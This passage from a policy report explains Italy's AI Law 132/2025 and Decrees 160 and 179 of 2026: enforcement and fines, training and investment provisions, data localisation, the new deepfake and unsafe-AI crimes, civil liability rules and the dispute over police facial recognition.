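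The draft had 51 articles and the published decree has 54, according to Zazoom's *Intelligenza artificiale che cosa cambia con le nuove regole targate Ue* (2026). Under the draft, ACN can demand information from providers, inspect them remotely or on site without warning, and check real-world tests of high-risk systems. It can open a case on its own initiative or after a serious incident, a complaint or a report from another authority. Any person or company with reason to suspect a breach of the AI Act can complain. Bank and insurance customers can also take such cases to the existing out-of-court dispute bodies.

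Fabi (2026), in *AI Act dal 2 agosto 2026, obblighi in vigore e rinvii*, puts the highest fines under the AI Act, those for banned practices, at up to 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. The maximum is 15 million euros or 3% for most other breaches, and 7.5 million euros or 1% for giving authorities false information. The higher of the two figures applies to large companies and the lower to small and medium-sized firms. A small firm with a turnover of 10 million euros would therefore risk at most 700,000 euros for a banned practice.

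The Italian draft grades fines within these limits and halves them for individuals. For minor breaches, the authority can instead order the company to stop or, if the breach has already ended, publish a statement naming it. A company that ignores the order faces a fine up to a third higher than the one for the original breach. The draft also rules out the discount that Italian law usually gives for paying an administrative fine early. Authorities must publish their penalties but can leave out names if publication would do disproportionate harm or endanger cybersecurity or a criminal investigation.

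For now, ACN mainly has the bans and the disclosure rules for chatbots and AI-made content to enforce, because the EU has postponed the high-risk duties. Casalini, Stringhi and Zampone (2026), in *Osservatorio 2 2026*, list the postponement as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The draft also left important procedures to further acts. The prime minister has to issue a decree, proposed by ACN, on how the agency conducts inspections. ACN's director has to set the procedure for complaints, and AgID needs internal rules before it can impose fines.

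AgID and ACN will also run a national "sandbox", where companies can develop and test AI systems under the authorities' supervision and guidance. Small firms and start-ups have priority. The coordination committee in the prime minister's office sets its general direction and the order in which companies are selected, so the government has a say in who benefits.

### Staff and training without new money

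Article 27 of the law forbids any new cost to the public finances except under Article 21, which gives the foreign ministry 300,000 euros a year in 2025 and 2026 to try out AI in its services to citizens and businesses. That money comes from funds already set aside for the ministry. Article 22 extends an existing tax break for skilled workers who move to Italy so that it also covers people who have done AI research.

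Critics say the law creates tasks without paying for them. This is also a legal problem, because Article 70 of the AI Act requires member states to give their authorities adequate money and staff. In papers published by the Senato della Repubblica, the government replies that ACN has grown steadily since its creation in 2021, already has suitable departments and may employ up to 669 people in 2026.

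The reply is less convincing for AgID. In the explanatory report, the government cites AgID's "persistent" staff shortages to justify letting the agency keep the fines it collects. But in the technical report on costs, it says AgID can manage by reallocating existing staff and systems. AgID's fines mostly concern certification bodies, so they are an uncertain source of income. ACN also receives the fines it imposes, to be spent first on supervision, which gives it some money of its own but also a financial interest in imposing penalties.

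The other large part of the decree covers training, which Consiglio dei Ministri's *Comunicato stampa del CdM n. 177/2026* (2026) calls the enabling condition of the national AI strategy. The largest sum is 100 million euros for teachers, also reported in Zazoom's *Il decreto sull’intelligenza artificiale approda in Gazzetta* (2026). The money is for courses on the risks that social media and AI pose to children. The draft sets the sum as a maximum and draws it from an existing 2021–2027 schools programme. The education ministry must also revise the curriculum guidelines for the *licei*, the academic upper secondary schools, which date from 2010.

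Many of the provisions for schools and adult education are optional or depend on existing budgets. Schools "may" teach about AI in civics lessons, and adult education centres are to offer courses within their means. Professional bodies, however, must include a minimum number of hours on AI in their members' continuing education, and have six months to change their rules. The draft also allows higher professional fees for work with riskier AI systems, on the grounds that checking their output takes more skill and effort. Ministries have a year to add this to the official fee scales.

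These rules partly address Camusso's complaint in the Senate that the law had no serious plan to train workers. They cover teachers, civil servants, health workers and members of the professions fairly well. A warehouse or call centre worker whose job is at risk gets much less, mainly access to the adult education courses.

### The billion euros

The law's largest sum is in Article 23, which authorises up to one billion euros of investment in companies, with no minimum and no timetable. The money comes from an existing fund that supports venture capital, so the government can direct it towards certain sectors without breaking the law's ban on new spending.

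The state buys equity or quasi-equity, meaning shares or instruments that behave much like them, so it can lose the money if a company fails and profit if it succeeds. CDP Venture Capital, a state-controlled investment company, manages the money. It can put the money into new dedicated funds or invest alongside them through its other funds. The enterprise ministry is the investor, and the digital department and ACN also have representatives on the funds' governing bodies.

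The money can go to innovative small and medium-sized firms operating in Italy, from the experimental stage to expansion, and to larger firms operating there that the government hopes to turn into "national technology champions". AI companies compete for the billion with firms in cybersecurity, quantum technology and telecommunications, including 5G, and the law reserves no share for any sector.

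Supporters can fairly say that equity suits young companies better than loans, which they often cannot repay, and that public money may attract private investors. But a billion euros over an unspecified period is a small sum for training advanced general-purpose models, and it could easily end up spread over many small stakes. It would more plausibly support companies that adapt existing models to Italian industry. It is unclear how much of the money has reached companies since the law took effect. Article 23 does not require the government to publish a running total, although Article 19 requires it to report to parliament every year on the national strategy.

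### Strategic data and Italian data centres

The aims of Article 5 include competitiveness and, within the European strategy, Italy's "technological sovereignty". To promote that sovereignty, public bodies choosing AI suppliers through electronic procurement platforms may prefer those that store and process strategic data in data centres in Italy and have their backup and recovery systems there too. They may also favour generative AI models with high standards of security and transparency in their training. These preferences are subject to competition law and the principles of non-discrimination and proportionality.

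The rule on Italian servers that the Chamber deleted went further. It was meant to protect citizens' sensitive data and made an exception only for military operations abroad. The opposition objected that dropping it would allow such data to leave the country, but the majority had a strong legal reason for deleting it. Since 2018 an EU regulation has banned national rules that tie non-personal data to a particular country unless public security justifies them, and the GDPR protects the free movement of personal data within the EU.

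The objection still has some merit, because "strategic" is narrower than "sensitive". The law does not define strategic data, but Italy's cloud rules for public bodies use the word for data whose loss or exposure could harm national security. A hospital's patient records are sensitive but not necessarily strategic, so Article 5 might not cover them, although data protection law does, wherever the servers are.

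A data centre's location is also a weak measure of who controls the data. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all have data centres in Italy, and a 2018 American law, the CLOUD Act, allows US authorities to demand data that American providers store abroad. A buyer could follow the preference in Article 5 and still depend on a foreign company, so the rule does more to encourage investment in Italian data centres than to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers.

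### The power over training data

The law contains three delegations allowing the government to legislate, one on training data in Article 16 and two in Article 24. All three ran until 10 October 2026 and could be extended only if parliament's time to give an opinion ended shortly before the deadline or after it. The government used Article 24 to issue Decree 179 and Legislative Decree 160/2026, the latter on liability and policing.

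It is less clear whether the government has used Article 16. The cover of Government Act 421 cites only Article 24, and Studio Cataldi also describes the published decree as an exercise of the power in that article. But the draft has a separate chapter on data, algorithms and mathematical methods for training, which is the subject of Article 16. In the explanatory report, the government says it kept the chapter strictly within a delegation about training. This could matter because the Constitutional Court can strike down a decree that goes beyond the power parliament granted.

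The chapter confirms that training data and methods can be trade secrets if they meet the usual conditions of being secret, having economic value and being reasonably protected. The owner can then use the existing remedies against theft or misuse in the courts that specialise in business disputes. Competitors remain free to discover the same method independently or through lawful reverse engineering. The chapter does not mention a model's weights, the numerical values that result from training, but these can still qualify under the general rule.

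Article 16 had called for broader rules, including on the rights and duties of anyone who wants to use data to train AI. The draft mainly protects companies that already have valuable data and methods. It does not help a newspaper find out whether a developer copied its articles, and the developer might invoke trade secrecy to refuse an answer. The newspaper would have to rely on copyright law and on the AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. If no other draft triggered the extension, the government would now need a new mandate from parliament to issue further rules by decree.

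## Crimes, liability and police facial recognition

Most of Law 132/2025 contains no penalties, but Article 26 changes the criminal code directly. In the text the Senate approved, it creates one new crime, raises the penalties for several old ones and adds a criminal sanction to copyright law. The government added another crime in Legislative Decree 160 of 9 September 2026, which also covers claims for damages and the use of AI by the police.

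### The deepfake crime

Article 612-quater of the criminal code applies to anyone who causes a person unjust harm by passing on, publishing or otherwise spreading, without that person's consent, images, video or voices falsified or altered with AI. The content must be able to mislead people about whether it is genuine. The penalty is one to five years in prison.

Prosecutors have to prove all of these elements, as well as intent. Rinaldini (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale*, points out that there is no crime until the harm has occurred, but that sending the content to a single person can be enough. Someone who makes a deepfake but does not share it does not commit this crime. The article also does not cover invented written quotations.

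The victim usually has to file a complaint, normally within three months of learning what happened. Prosecutors can act without one if the victim is incapable because of age or illness, if the target is a public authority attacked because of its functions, or if the case is connected with another crime that they must prosecute anyway.

If a comedian posts an AI video of a party leader singing and clearly labels it as AI-made, the video is unlikely to deceive anyone, so the comedian commits no crime, even if the politician is embarrassed. Someone who crops out the label and reposts the clip as real might be committing one. The article has no exception for satire, so the outcome for a realistic parody without a label could depend on whether a court considers the harm unjust.

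A student who sends a friend a realistic AI nude of a classmate probably commits the crime if the classmate suffers harm. But the same picture on a website that openly advertises fakes may fall outside the article, because visitors know it isn't real. The victim can be just as humiliated, so the deception requirement suits political disinformation better than sexual abuse. Other crimes cover some of these cases, including defamation and, for victims under 18, virtual child pornography.

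In February 2025, fraudsters used a clone of the defence minister Guido Crosetto's voice to ask businesspeople for money. Article 612-quater protects the minister, who did not consent, if such calls damage him. Prosecutors could act without a complaint from him only if the callers targeted him because of his official functions, and the callers might argue that they just wanted money. The people who paid would rely on fraud law.

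### Higher penalties and data mining

The sentence in the fraud case could rise by up to a third under a new general aggravating circumstance. It applies to any crime committed with AI if the technology was an insidious means, made defence harder or worsened the consequences. Using a chatbot to correct the spelling in a threatening letter would probably not count.

Article 26 also sets a longer prison term, two to six years instead of one to five, for using AI-based deception to stop people from exercising a political right or to make them exercise it against their will. A cloned voice telling voters that their polling station has closed would be covered if prosecutors can show that it kept someone from voting. The rule is harder to apply to a deepfake that makes a candidate look corrupt, because prosecutors would have to show that it changed somebody's vote. For market manipulation with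 AI, Article 26 sets a prison term of two to seven years, and the law on financial markets adds a fine of 25,000 to six million euros.

The rule on text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of large numbers of works, matters more to developers of AI models. Article 25 allows such mining for AI within limits that Italy had already adopted from the EU's 2019 copyright directive. The developer must have lawful access to the works. Research organisations and cultural institutions may mine them for scientific research, and others may mine them unless the copyright holder has reserved that right.

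Article 26 makes it a crime to exceed these limits, with or without AI. The penalty is a fine of about 50 to 2,000 euros, which would not deter a large company. The law could still help a newspaper that suspects a developer of copying its articles, because prosecutors can search offices and seize records. These powers are much less useful if the developer trained the model abroad.

### Unsafe high-risk systems

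Decree 160, in force since 30 September 2026, adds Article 437-bis to the criminal code. The article applies to people who design, train, produce, sell or professionally use high-risk AI systems. They commit a crime if they omit the necessary technical safety measures or human oversight and thereby create a concrete danger to life, safety or the security of the state, even if nobody is injured.

If a hospital let software rank emergency patients without anyone checking the results, and this put a patient's life in danger, those responsible could face prosecution. Rinaldini notes that a company using AI to screen job applicants may also have a high-risk system, but a rejected application seems unlikely to endanger someone's life.

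In the June draft, the penalty was one to five years for endangering individuals and two to eight for endangering the public or the state. NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026) reports that the published decree is milder, applying the higher range only to danger to state security. Outsiders who tamper with a high-risk system face two to six years, or three to ten in the most serious cases.

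A submission to the Chamber of Deputies in July objected to the wording of the crime and to prison terms of up to ten years. The timing is also a problem because the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems have been postponed, so a court might punish someone for omitting measures that EU law does not yet require. The draft referred to safety measures "previste" (laid down) for these systems, and a defendant could argue that none had yet been laid down.

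Legal scholars had doubts before the draft existed. Picotti, in *I contenuti penali della legge sull'intelligenza artificiale*, thought parliament had authorised new crimes without clear criteria. Maiello (2025) worried that crimes of omission could encourage defensive medicine, in which doctors choose tests and treatments to protect themselves from prosecution.

The government said in its explanatory report on the draft, which the Senate published, that the crime punishes a human omission and requires a concrete danger, so a breach of the AI Act alone is not enough. It also limited liability for negligence to gross negligence, following a 2017 law on medical liability, because technical standards change quickly. Rinaldini supports these limits but fears that courts could read gross negligence so broadly that people become liable for any technical failure. She also reports that the August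 version has a separate rule for professional users who intentionally omit human oversight.

Under a 2001 decree, a company is also liable for certain crimes that its managers or staff commit in its interest, unless it had an effective system to prevent them. Decree 160 adds Article 437-bis and the deepfake crime to these crimes. Courts calculate the fines in units worth about 258 to 1,549 euros each. For unsafe AI, the range in the draft is 600 to 1,000 units, or roughly 155,000 to 1.5 million euros. For deepfakes, it is 200 to 700 units, or about 52,000 to 1.1 million euros.

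Courts can also bar a company from public contracts, subsidies and advertising, or suspend its licences, but cannot close the business. A company may be liable even if nobody identifies the individual culprit. Rinaldini thinks this could matter a great deal for AI, because developers, suppliers and users each control part of a system.

A deepfake victim may care more about getting the content removed than about the offender's sentence. The draft extended the rules on preventive seizure so that courts could order online platforms to block AI-made content before a trial ends.

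### Claims for damages

In 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed directive on civil liability for AI. Decree 160 fills part of the gap in Italian law. The government's main reason was that injured people often cannot find out how a system works, while its suppliers and users can.

Article 17 of the draft gives claimants access to evidence in every claim for damage from the use of AI, whether or not the parties had a contract. Studio Cataldi's *IA*, which covers the published decree, explains that the claimant can ask the judge to order disclosure of technical documentation and information about risk management and human oversight. If the other side ignores the order, the judge can take this into account when deciding whether the claimant has proved the facts.

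Under a separate rule, courts presume that a breach of the AI Act caused the damage. For example, a patient whose cancer went undetected because hospital software classified a scan as normal could first obtain records of how the hospital supervised the software. If the records showed a breach of an AI Act duty, the court could presume that the breach caused the harm. The patient would still have to prove the breach and the harm.

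The delay to the high-risk duties weakens this presumption for now, because there are fewer duties to breach. Access to evidence does not depend on a breach, so it is more useful in the meantime. Claimants can also sue in a court near their home and claim directly from the defendant's insurer.

The July submission that criticised Article 437-bis also objected to the civil rules and to the guarantees for operators that comply with the AI Act. The objection is fairly weak on causation, since the presumption requires a breach. It is stronger on disclosure, because a company that has followed all the rules may still have to hand over sensitive technical documents.

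### The facial recognition dispute

Italian police used facial recognition before the decree. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI Justice Atlas* (2026) lists SARI, which compares faces with police images but not in real time. In 2021 the Garante rejected a live version because it had no adequate legal basis. The AI Act allows police to use live facial recognition in public places for only a few purposes.

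The draft that the cabinet approved on 10 June 2026 contained three procedures. The first allowed live searches to prevent terrorist attacks and serious threats to life, and to find missing people or victims of kidnapping, trafficking or sexual exploitation. A prosecutor could authorise these searches for up to 15 days at a time, at the request of senior police officers. In an emergency, the police could start first and request authorisation within 24 hours.

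The second procedure covered live searches for suspects and fugitives in criminal investigations. A judge had to authorise them at the prosecutor's request. The suspected crime had to be on the AI Act's list and carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. The AI Act already contains the four-year threshold, although the government presented it as an Italian restriction.

The third covered recognition after a crime, using cameras at places and events with particular public order needs. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Hi-tech rules* gives stadiums and large gatherings as examples. The system could record the facial data of everyone who entered and store it for up to seven days with their names and, where available, seat numbers. After a crime, police could compare those faces with footage of a suspect. A designated officer was responsible for the search, and the draft did not require a judge's approval.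 The AI Act has an exception that allows searches without this approval when police are first identifying a possible suspect from objective facts linked to the crime.

Interior minister Matteo Piantedosi promised that "this won't be a Big Brother". According to The Local's *Italy approves first rules on use of AI by police* (2026), he also said that all AI tools in police work would require human oversight and judicial authorisation. The draft did not match this second promise, because facial recognition after a crime needed only a police officer.

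Critics focused on how many people would be affected and who would control the searches. In *AI Act all'italiana* (2 July 2026), Padella warned that ambiguities and weak controls could make the European safeguards meaningless, and objected to databases of everyone at public events. Opposition parties and privacy advocates warned of mass surveillance, according to the OECD's *Italian Government Faces Backlash Over Expanded Police Use of AI Facial Recognition* (2026), an automated summary in its AI incident monitor. The draft banned untargeted identification not linked to a specific crime. But the cameras would still record people who weren't suspected of anything, so the critics were right about the collection of data, even if police never searched most of it.

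At the parliamentary hearings in July, a legal expert said European law did not strictly require a judge to approve preventive searches, but that a judge's approval would be preferable. This view is supported by a 2021 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a prosecutor who directs an investigation is not independent enough to authorise access to phone data. The comparison is imperfect because a preventive search can take place before any investigation.

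The lawyer Micozzi (2026) found in *Relazione per l'audizione* that the draft did not fully follow the criteria parliament had set. Il Sole 24 Ore pointed to a possible loophole in Article 8, which required police to delete the results of an unauthorised live search, except for data lawfully obtained "on another legal basis", but did not specify that basis.

The dispute also divided the majority. *Riconoscimento facciale e intelligenza artificiale, più garanzie. Tutto il decreto* (Vinciguerra, 2026) describes a warning from Brussels and a week of clashes between Fratelli d'Italia and Forza Italia. On 4 August the cabinet approved a compromise. Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (2026) links its changes to the EU warning. The safeguards listed in il Giornale's *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026) are checks by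 both a prosecutor and a judge, no permanent biometric archives, and deletion after seven days. Vinciguerra also reports a stronger role for the Garante.

The seven-day limit was already in the June draft, so the more important change would be requiring a judge's approval for preventive searches. The table compares the draft with accounts of the decree published in September.

| Issue | June draft | Published decree |
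|---|---|---|
| Live search for prevention or missing people | A prosecutor authorises it | The "judicial authority" authorises it, according to NT+ Diritto |
| Live search in an investigation | A judge authorises it at the prosecutor's request | The "judicial authority" authorises it |
| Recognition after a crime | A police officer is responsible | Allowed only after a crime |
| Faces recorded at events | Stored with names for up to seven days | Stored for seven days, with a possible link to ticket holders' details |
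| Live search for an unidentified suspect | Expressly allowed | Studio Cataldi mentions people against whom there is sufficient evidence, and fugitives |

In Italian law, "judicial authority" can mean either a prosecutor or a judge, so the phrase does not confirm the double check that newspapers described in August. "Sufficient evidence" does not clearly exclude unidentified suspects. Police may have a clear video of someone committing a robbery without knowing the person's name, which is what facial recognition after a crime is meant to find.

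Piantedosi, quoted by Il Sole 24 Ore, called AI "a support tool, not an automated police officer". This is a fair description of who formally decides, since the draft required a qualified person to review results before they affected anyone's legal position and prohibited adverse decisions based only on a facial match.

But the software still strongly influences whom the police investigate. If it wrongly matched one face in 10,000, searching a stadium crowd of 50,000 would flag about five innocent people. An officer would choose among people the software had selected, and even weak additional evidence might satisfy the rule against relying on the match alone. For live systems, the draft left the minimum accuracy requirements to a later ministerial decree.

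Article 6 of Law 132/2025 excludes defence and intelligence from its scope, as well as police work against terrorism and certain cybercrimes when the purpose is national security. Preventing a terrorist attack is one of the purposes for which Decree 160 requires authorisation, so the safeguards could depend on whether the authorities classify an operation as ordinary policing or national security. The government sets the detailed rules for the intelligence services, and for private companies working solely on national security, in a regulation that it does not have to publish.
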